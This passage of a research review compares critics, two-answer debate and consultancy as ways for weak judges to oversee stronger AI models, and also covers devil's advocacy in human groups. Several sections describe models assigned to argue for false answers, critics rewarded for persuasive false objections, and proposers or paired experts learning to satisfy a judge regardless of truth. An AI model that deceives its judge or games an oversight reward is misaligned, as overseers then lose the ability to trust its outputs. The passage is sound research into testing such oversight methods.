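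The June version adds three sets of mathematics problems anyway, still scored by the final answer. The table gives macro-F1.

| Pairing | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Smaller Qwen | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two as successes because debate beat consultancy, which brings their total to five of eight combinations of models and subject. But consultancy did worse than the answer alone on all three. The gpt-oss judge did slightly better with no argument than with a debate, so its gain over consultancy came only from avoiding the harm a consultant did. Compared with the answer alone, a critic clearly helped in four of the eight combinations.

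Bad labels may also have affected the team's earlier experiments, which used a partly corrected version of BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that judges who saw only the answers did as well or better. Those experiments also used weaker models, such as GPT-5-mini judged by GPT-5-nano, and some had two proposers.

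A later review found problems in 646 of the original 1,140 tasks. One task required a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January, that makes ten entries, but the test required nine. A judge that approved a correct program for this task would have counted as fooled. The researchers later dropped the benchmark.

### What a developer would need to check first

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic on a small set of answers whose correctness is known before using it to label training data. The developer should measure whether the critic classifies these answers better than the judge does alone, then read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is more a sensible precaution than an established rule, because the May experiments included only five pairings.

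The test needs reliable labels, which are scarce for the work that motivates the research, such as experiment designs and long research plans. A flaw in a research plan may also be harder to confirm than an input that makes a program fail, so a judge that checks programs well might simply trust the critic when judging plans. The researchers only prompted their models, so even a critic that passes the test could stop being useful once a proposer is trained against the judge's verdicts.

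## Critics compared with debaters who defend rival answers

Researchers have studied two-answer debate for longer than they have studied critics like those Elasky and colleagues tested. Much of the evidence that an opponent helps a judge therefore comes from opponents who also defended their own answer.

### What a rival answer adds

Suppose someone who hasn't read a story has to judge the answer "The captain left the ship because he was ill". A critic can object that the story never mentions an illness. A debater with a rival answer might argue that the captain's superiors recalled him, and quote the order.

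The judge can now compare two explanations instead of deciding whether one is good enough. In theory, the judge may not have to do anything else. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank any two vacation destinations and both debaters play perfectly, one suggestion and one counter-suggestion are enough to find the best destination, even if the judge has no idea how good a vacation could be.

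A rival answer also helps when a flaw doesn't show whether the final answer is wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic has to argue for the true verdict, whether the solution is right or wrong, and the judge decides only whether the final answer is correct. A faulty step can still lead to the right number, so a judge who learns of a faulty step may have to work out the answer alone. A rival answer would give the judge a second number to test.

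An opponent who has to defend an answer also looks for different evidence than a critic does. A critic could confirm that the captain was never ill without noticing the order that recalled him.

A debater's rival answer is also open to attack, which limits the objections the debater can raise. For example, a debater who objects that the story never states the captain's motives also undermines their own answer. A critic can raise the same objection freely because it has no answer to defend.

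### What it costs

If a question has two options and one is right, two-answer debate requires one debater to argue for the wrong one. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer, partly because they did not want to train models to deceive. In their experiments, however, they told one debater to lie, reasoning that honesty is the best strategy if the honest debater beats every liar.

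Debaters assigned to defend a wrong answer may be less persuasive than models that believe it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports this, but the study used subjective questions, so it can't show how much the effect changes accuracy. If the effect also holds for factual questions, experiments with assigned sides underestimate how convincing a mistaken model can be.

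Both answers may also be wrong. Suppose two proposers each solve 40% of a set of hard problems and their errors are independent. Both will fail on 36% of the problems, and on those a judge who has to pick a winner rewards a wrong answer. Models that tend to fail on the same problems will both be wrong more often. On open-ended tasks, two different programs may both be correct, and the judge still has to reject one. A judge who rules on each answer separately can reject both or accept both.

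Irving and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. On the vacation question, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. It is hard, though, to keep admitting ignorance from becoming a safe reply to every question.

### Stories hidden from the judge

Two-answer debate had its first clear successes in reading comprehension. Kenton and colleagues recount that in earlier experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

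In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued and judged questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. In consultancy, where only one person argued, the researchers assigned that person's answer at random.

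*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question, with language models as the debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Study | Speakers | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
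| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With human speakers, judges needed fewer rounds in debate than in consultancy (2.7 against 4.0) and saw less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could trust a claim the opponent had failed to refute, so the speaker needed fewer quotations to support it.

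The judges' scores were less favorable. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so saying "50%" at the start and stopping earned −1. Human debate averaged −0.89, but human consultancy averaged −1.24, and the two settings with GPT-4 averaged −1.16 and −1.20. In those three settings, the average judge would have scored higher by saying "50%" at the start and stopping.

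In 2023, GPT-4 was also poor at arguing for wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants. When it argued for a right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time. Judges therefore did worse with more skilled consultants but better with more skilled debaters. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how hard they optimised the arguments for persuasiveness.

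These experiments favour debate because the judge has no access to the evidence. An AI judge in Khan and colleagues' study was right 48% of the time with no help, 76% after a debate and about 93% after reading the story. Debate closed roughly three-fifths of the gap between no help and reading the story, but much of what it gave the judge was text that the researchers had withheld. A supervisor who can already see all the code or the whole proof lacks understanding rather than text, and quotations may not help with that.

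The results also depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

The experiments also do not show that the opponent needed an answer to defend. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent could have supplied that evidence, but so could a critic with the story and the quotation tool.

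### When the judge sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the advantage holds when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. The other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions with images, gave the judge and debaters the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying strength served as judges.

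With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. The comparison with a judge working alone was much less favourable:

- On the hidden articles, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all four did better still when they could read the article.
- On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.
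- On questions with images, debate made no clear difference.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so its result is less relevant to supervising a stronger model. The results for the two judges in the middle are the most relevant, and Kenton and colleagues see little or no benefit for those judges.

Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference either. In a one-round debate, both sides argue at the same time, so neither can reply to the other. The replies therefore added no measurable benefit on these tasks, and any benefit from debate came from hearing a case for each answer. Elasky and colleagues later found that rebuttals between a proposer and a critic also added no measurable benefit.

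### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Assigning the consultant a wrong answer half of the time lowers the judge's score whatever the quality of the arguments. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the right answers that a consultant argues for and 60% of the wrong ones. With assigned answers, the judge is right 65% of the time:

(90% + 40%) / 2 = 65%

Now let the consultant choose. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. If the judge accepts answers at the same rates, accuracy rises to 82%:

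0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 40% = 82%

If debate brings the judge to 75% accuracy, it beats consultancy in the first calculation and loses to it in the second, although the judge is equally gullible in both. The second figure is probably a little too high, because models tend to choose wrong answers on harder questions, where judges also do worse.

Kenton and colleagues ran this comparison on existing transcripts, selecting those in which a speaker's assigned answer matched the one it would have given unprompted. In "open debate", the opponent had to defend the other answer.

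Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing when the chosen answer was wrong, but slightly worse when it was right, because the opponent argued against it. Since 84% of the chosen answers were right, losing one percentage point on those cancels a gain of about five points on the wrong ones. Overall, judges were no more accurate with open debate than with open consultancy, and on the hidden articles they were less accurate with open debate.

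The tradeoff may still be worthwhile for training, because accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters argue for the same answer, which might avoid the loss of accuracy on right answers. Elasky and colleagues' critic has much the same freedom.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people against a similar baseline. Each of 192 participants answered four questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, with help from a chatbot that answered exactly three correctly. Half of the participants first read an argument for each of the two possible answers.

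Participants who had read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the chatbot alone. The study found no significant overall benefit from reading both arguments. Participants who had read both did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. The probabilities these participants gave were less accurate on average, even though they chose the right answer slightly more often.

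### The agent score difference

Letting the consultant choose creates a different problem, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* illustrates with a judge who believes whatever the model says. If the model is right 90% of the time, so is the judge. The procedure then looks excellent even though the judge provides no oversight, and a model that started to lie would face no penalty.

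The benchmark therefore measures how much better a model does by telling the truth. Its agent score difference (ASD) comes from running the procedure twice on each question. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and *p*_T is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other it argues for the false answer, and *p*_F is the probability that the judge gives to that one:

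ASD = log *p*_T − log *p*_F

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A judge who believes everything assigns probability 1 in both runs, so the ASD is 0.

In a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, both runs produce the same transcript. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and the ASD is about 1.39. In this kind of debate, measuring the judge's accuracy is equivalent to measuring the incentive to be honest. The two measures are not equivalent in consultancy, so the benchmark's developers object to earlier comparisons based on accuracy alone.

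They tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models arguing, some of them with calculators. To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithm with a squared-error score. With that score, the ASD equals 2(*p*_T − *p*_F), twice the gap between the two probabilities.

| Procedure | ASD | Gap in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
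| One argument, with no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Two-answer debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

Debate rewarded honesty most. It led consultancy by more than 50 points but the judge alone by only 6 to 9, so most of its apparent advantage over consultancy comes from how badly consultancy does. Consultancy also did far worse than a single argument with no questions, which suggests that letting a weak judge question a persuasive model gives the model more chances to mislead.

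The experiment is small, and it assumes that a model told to lie behaves like one that has learned to. It also did not include a critic, although the ASD could be used to evaluate one. By this measure, a critic improves the incentive to be truthful only if it reduces the judge's belief in false answers by a larger proportion than its belief in true ones. For example, the ASD is 0.29 when the judge believes a model with probability 0.8 if it is truthful and 0.6 if it lies. If a critic's objections lower these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.2, the ASD rises to 1.25. If the critic attacks every answer equally well and halves both probabilities, the ASD stays at 0.29.

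### People and models with prior beliefs

Debate faces a harder test when the judge already believes the wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues extended this to 507 people and eight AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges held a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for assigned statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

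People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the two groups started 10 points apart. The debate group began below 50%, and people who guessed again would have moved towards 50%, which could account for up to about half of the improvement. The final figures differ by 9 points, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The COVID-19 study is a cleaner comparison because both groups started at nearly the same accuracy.

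The table shows how accurate five of the AI judges were before and after a debate. For the last two columns, the researchers told the judge to hold a general belief about the topic, which was true in half of the cases and false in the other half.

| Judge | Own beliefs, before | Own beliefs, after | Assigned beliefs, before | Assigned beliefs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
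| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Only GPT-5.2 gained significantly when the judges relied on their own beliefs. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but may not help weaker AI supervisors, which would be a problem for developers who want to automate the judging.

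The contrast between people and models is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The people began near 50% accuracy and the models mostly above 80%, so the models had fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. When the models were assigned beliefs that lowered their starting accuracy to the people's level, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points. Whether debate helps an AI judge seems to depend on the model and what it already believes.

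### Experts who can change their minds

In most debates, a speaker may not concede. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested a method that allows it. Two models answer a difficult multiple-choice question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the premise or step on which the disagreement depends (the crux), then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns, and a weaker model reads the discussion and decides.

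The researchers kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two experts was right. Besides standard debate, they tested double consultancy, in which each expert argues for its own answer without seeing the other's argument. The table gives average accuracy across three sets of questions and two weak judges.

| Experts | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Joint resolution | Stronger expert alone |
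|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Joint resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate did no better than chance, which was 50% because one of the two answers was always right. Double consultancy beat debate by nearly 8 points. It differs from debate mainly in that the experts don't respond to each other, so for these weak judges, letting the experts attack each other's answers did more harm than good.

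Joint resolution didn't make the judges more discerning. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 out of 607. The result therefore depended almost entirely on which expert gave way. Sometimes the expert who was right gave way, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On average, trusting the stronger expert would have worked slightly better, although a real judge may not know which expert that is.

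With stronger judges, the method lost its advantage and finished about 3 points behind debate. It also assumes that both experts are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues accept that a dishonest expert could defeat it, as one could defeat debate, and they did not train any models with it. Two models rewarded for agreeing could learn to agree on whatever the judge would accept.

Choosing only cases where exactly one expert is right also excludes cases where both are wrong. When two experts start with different wrong answers, the best they can do is keep disagreeing, because these rules only let each expert keep its answer or adopt the other's. A critic could tell the judge to reject both answers.

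### Does the opponent need an answer of its own?

None of these studies of two-answer debate included a critic that offered no answer, and Elasky and colleagues' main experiments with critics did not include two-answer debate. Each study supports comparisons among its own procedures, such as debate against consultancy or joint resolution. Any ranking of a single critique against a debater who defends a rival answer has to be inferred from studies with different tasks, judges and measures. Elasky and colleagues call direct comparison with the earlier work difficult, and say their conditions for a useful critic do not apply straightforwardly to debaters with assigned sides.

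Kenton and colleagues' judges did slightly worse on right answers when an opponent had to argue against those answers. Elasky and colleagues' judges rarely rejected right solutions to the logic puzzles, where the critic was free to agree and usually did. This suggests that judges are less likely to reject right answers when the critic can agree, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

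The closest thing to a direct test is a 2018 experiment that involved no language. Irving and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from only four or six pixels, and used it as the judge. An honest player and a liar, who could both see the whole image, took turns revealing pixels to the judge. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the judge chose between that digit and the honest player's. In the other, the liar named nothing and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. That liar resembles a hostile critic, who only has to make the judge reject the right answer.

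| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar names nothing | Honest player wins, liar names a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar had to name a digit, its success rate in four-pixel games fell from 40% to 15%, even though it could name whichever false digit worked best. Irving and colleagues explain that a liar who has committed to a digit can't change its claim in response to the honest player's moves. Commitment also made moving second less of an advantage. Without it, the honest player won 68% of four-pixel games when moving second and 51% when moving first. With it, the figures were 87% and 84%.

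Part of this improvement came from giving the judge fewer options. Without a named rival, the judge chose among ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong ones. Naming a rival reduced the choice to two digits. It also restricted the liar, and because the experiment made both changes at once, it can't show how much each contributed.

A debater's false answer was also harder to expose when the rules excluded the relevant evidence. The liar succeeded most often by claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only the bright pixels that form the digit, so the honest player could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

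The test covers only cases where an opponent attacks a right answer by searching for the most misleading pixels. Elasky and colleagues' critics were not trying to mislead. Having to defend an answer may therefore matter more for a hostile critic than for a cooperative one.

A cleaner experiment would give two opponents the same model, evidence and word limit, and require only one of them to defend an alternative. In both conditions, the judge would rule only on the original answer. The experiment would also need open-ended tasks, because when there are only two options, criticizing one amounts to defending the other.

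## Devil's advocates and counter-plans in human groups

Management researchers have long compared two ways of challenging a plan. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the plan without offering an alternative, as a critic does. In dialectical inquiry, the opponent also argues for a counter-plan, like a debater with a rival answer.

### The two procedures

Mason (1969) wrote in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* that a good planning method should expose the assumptions behind a plan, so that managers can reconsider them, and suggest new and more relevant assumptions.

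Suppose a bakery chain plans to open ten shops in town centres. A devil's advocate might point out that the plan works only if people keep shopping there. The managers now know what the plan depends on, which meets Mason's first requirement, but they have no alternative to it. In dialectical inquiry, the opponent starts from the opposite assumption, that shoppers are leaving town centres, and argues for selling through supermarkets instead. The managers hear both cases and settle on a plan, which may combine the two.

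Mason tried the method on the strategic planning of RMK Abrasives and reported that it revealed assumptions. Mitroff (1971) expressed the method mathematically in *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems*, building on the principle that people understand an issue only by witnessing the strongest possible debate about it.

According to *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (1978), early field studies had found that people generally liked dialectical inquiry but had not shown that it led to better plans. Cosier (1981) then asked whether the counter-plan was needed, since a devil's advocate might bring out the same assumptions without one.

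In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both methods with ordinary discussion. In both, half of the group wrote recommendations for a company and listed the assumptions behind them. In devil's advocacy, the other half criticised this work, and the first half revised it until everyone could accept the result. In dialectical inquiry, the other half wrote assumptions that contradicted the first half's, along with counter-recommendations. The two halves debated until they agreed on the assumptions, then wrote final recommendations together.

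### Two opponents against no opponent

In the 1986 experiment, groups that used either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than groups that talked until they reached a consensus. The two methods differed only on assumptions, where dialectical inquiry did better. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and accepted its decision more readily.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-advancing middle managers with experience of strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again outperformed consensus, and people were again less willing to accept the decisions these methods produced. This time the two methods did not differ.

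Later comparisons favored different methods. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but the groups took longer to finish their plans. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business simulation with students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry left companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and participants liked it best.

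Other studies used a different baseline, the "expert" approach, in which decision-makers work from the analysis and proposals of staff experts. This resembles consultancy because the adviser has no opponent. In one such experiment, described in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants read or watched material about a company and then produced their own strategies. The material came with an expert's proposal alone, with a devil's advocate's critique, or with a dialectical debate.

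Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, tried to resolve the dispute between supporters of the two methods. Schwenk's larger 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy improved decisions compared with the expert approach. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise more than 20 years of research as showing that both methods outperform the expert approach.

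Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published since Mason's. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Practising managers and company leaders took part in the field studies, whereas most experiments used students with no one in charge. That might explain the split. The field studies' weaker measures might also explain it, since a manager's approval of a method is poor evidence that it produced a better plan.

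The tasks may also have biased some comparisons. In much of the early work, people predicted an outcome from several numerical cues over many trials. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, argue that features of this task biased the findings. Their own results suggest that the order in which people received the material may also have mattered.

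The evidence that having an opponent helps is therefore much stronger than any evidence that giving the opponent a counter-plan helps further. This is mildly encouraging for AI critics, because it suggests that an objection can be useful on its own.

### Equal partners and rated plans

In these groups, however, the critic was no more capable than the listeners. A manager who attacked the bakery's plan could probably have written a similar one, and the others could judge the objection from their own experience. In scalable oversight, the critic usually knows much more than the judge. A counter-plan might help such a judge more, or it might just give a persuasive model a second way to mislead.

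The groups also revised plans instead of only accepting or rejecting them. The planners used a devil's advocate's criticism to improve the plan, so the experiments measured the final product. This resembles training that rewards a critic when its criticism leads to a successful revision.

Nobody knew the right strategy for the companies in the planning cases, so raters scored the recommendations and assumptions. Raters may prefer a plan that lists its assumptions clearly, which both methods push groups to do. The prediction tasks had known answers but were much narrower than a strategic plan.

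### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

A devil's advocate objects because someone assigned them the role. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, tested whether the same objection works as well when the group knows the role was assigned.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and learned on the first ballot that two others also favoured a low payment. In some conditions a third person, B, argued for a high payment. Participants learned either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's preprogrammed arguments were identical either way. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

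In early work of this kind, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. One possible reason is that they didn't know what the advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate:

- one whose real opinion was unknown
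- one known to hold the assigned position
- one known to disagree with the assigned position

They measured the number and quality of people's solutions as well as their thoughts. The sincere dissenter did better than all three.

It is reasonable to discount assigned dissent somewhat. A colleague's sincere disagreement, based on the same information, is evidence in itself, whereas an assigned objection would have been raised whatever the facts were. But this can't fully explain the result, because the group also discounted an advocate it knew believed the position. The explanation in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, is that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

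Judges have some reason to discount objections from an AI critic that has to object. Nemeth's results suggest that human judges may also respond to a compulsory objection by strengthening their first opinion, which a critic that is free to agree might avoid. However, the experiments measured how widely people thought, not whether they then accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Judges also have less reason to care whether the critic was sincere when they can run a failing test that shows the flaw.

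### A language model as devil's advocate

A language model can play devil's advocate without risking its standing in the group, which is one reason researchers have tried it. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that came close to a critique-only protocol and had known outcomes.

Groups of three read the profile of a criminal defendant and predicted whether that person would reoffend within two years. Each member first predicted alone. The group then saw the prediction of a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case and decided by majority. The researchers had trained RiskComp without Black defendants who had few prior crimes, so that it would do badly on them. In the experiment's cases, it was right 37.5% of the time on those defendants and 62.5% on the others, or about 56% overall.

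GPT-3.5 played the devil's advocate in four versions. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view. For each target, it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout the discussion. The interactive versions checked every chat message and replied with a challenge only if the message contained an argument supporting their target.

The experiment included 350 people in 120 groups, 24 of which had no devil's advocate. Only the interactive attack on RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). For a right-or-wrong outcome, one standard deviation is at most about 50 percentage points, so the gain was at most about 7 points, or roughly half a case out of the eight each group decided.

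Even this result is fragile. The study compared four versions with the same control group, so the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold could be as high as 20%. The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of defendant RiskComp had trained on. The main reason to have a critic was to catch RiskComp's errors, but no version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on RiskComp when it was wrong.

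The devil's advocate couldn't focus on RiskComp's errors because it had to attack every prediction, including the 56% that were right, and didn't know which defendants were missing from the training data. The experiment also can't separate criticism from advocacy, because with only two possible outcomes, arguing against one means arguing for the other.

People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition did. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues suggest that constant argument caused some discomfort. Similarly, the consensus groups of the 1980s made worse decisions but were happier with them. Some participants also lost patience when the model repeated itself, and one group decided to let the devil "dance by its own".

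### Larger gains with a mixed intervention

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a newer experiment, but the model did more than raise objections. In the experiment, 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a faculty job. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the other two had three each. Each member saw only some of the ratings, and those ratings favoured a different candidate for each member, so the group had to combine what its members knew.

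In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or challenge an early consensus. It sent its messages either to the whole group or privately to each member. It knew the candidates' ratings only from the chat. Groups without help unanimously chose the best candidate 15 times out of 46 (32.6%), while groups with help did so 26 times out of 46 (56.5%) in each condition.

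Nearly everyone received a summary, while 56% of people in the private condition and 76% in the group condition received a devil's advocate message. The experiment had no condition with only the devil's advocate, so how much it contributed to the gain is unknown. Part of the gain may also come from helping groups agree, because groups with help were much more likely to vote unanimously, and a correct majority with one dissenter counted as a failure.

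Under the instructions, the model also had to name a rival candidate and give strong reasons for choosing that person. Córdova and colleagues call this a devil's advocate, but in Mason's terms it is closer to dialectical inquiry.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a less favourable result from a larger experiment with the same kind of task. Among 281 groups choosing a city for a sporting event, a GPT-4o facilitator increased the amount of information people shared, but neither it nor human facilitators had a significant effect on the final decision. The two studies used different models and interventions, so the gain in the later study needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

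No critic in these experiments clearly had more information than its human judges. GPT-3.5 had the same defendant profiles as the groups, and GPT-5 had less information about the candidates than the group as a whole.

### When people ignore the machine

People may also give a model's objections little weight because they come from a model. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus, and the instructions steered the two sides towards different options. In one version, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

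With the first version, juniors rated their overall experience of the decision process at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.8 without AI. With the second, the rating was 2.9, and juniors also felt less safe expressing disagreement. Across the experiment, final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the study can't show whether either version improved the decisions. Only about a dozen juniors used each version.

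The private channel made sincere dissent look like an AI playing a role. Several juniors said the group overlooked the points they had sent through it, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

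## Training a model against its critic

Most experiments with critics end with the judge's verdict, but training uses that verdict as a reward to update both the proposer and the critic. The proposer learns to write answers that survive criticism, and the critic learns to write objections that persuade the judge. Neither model is rewarded directly for being right, so the method works only if being right is the easiest way to get the reward.

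### A game with three answers

When the verdict becomes the reward, the two models play the max–min game described earlier, where *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's confidence in answer *a* after critique *c*:

max over *a* of ( min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*) )

Suppose the proposer can write three programs and the critic has two critiques of each.

| Program | Judge alone | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Worst case |
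|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B, polished but wrong | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C, wrong | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, training would favour B, which the judge rates highest. With a critic, B scores only 0.20, because its second critique includes an input on which B fails, and A wins with 0.60. A would still win if the critic picked between its two critiques at random, as the average scores would be 0.625, 0.525 and 0.225.

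But the critic gets the same reward for a false objection as for a true one. A false objection that lowered A's score to 0.15 would make B win. A false objection that works equally well against every answer does less harm. If it halved all the worst-case scores, A would still come first with 0.30, but a judge who approves only answers above 0.50 would reject all three. The proposer can therefore keep improving while the judge's verdicts get worse.

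### Selection as a stand-in for training

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment imitated it with best-of-N selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers and 50 critiques of every answer. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each pair of answer and critique with "yes" or "no", and the relative probability of "yes" served as *J*. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved in 5% to 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

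Best-of-*n* draws *n* answers from the pool, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the *N* answers have ranks from 1 (lowest) to *N* (highest), the chance of keeping the answer of rank *r* is

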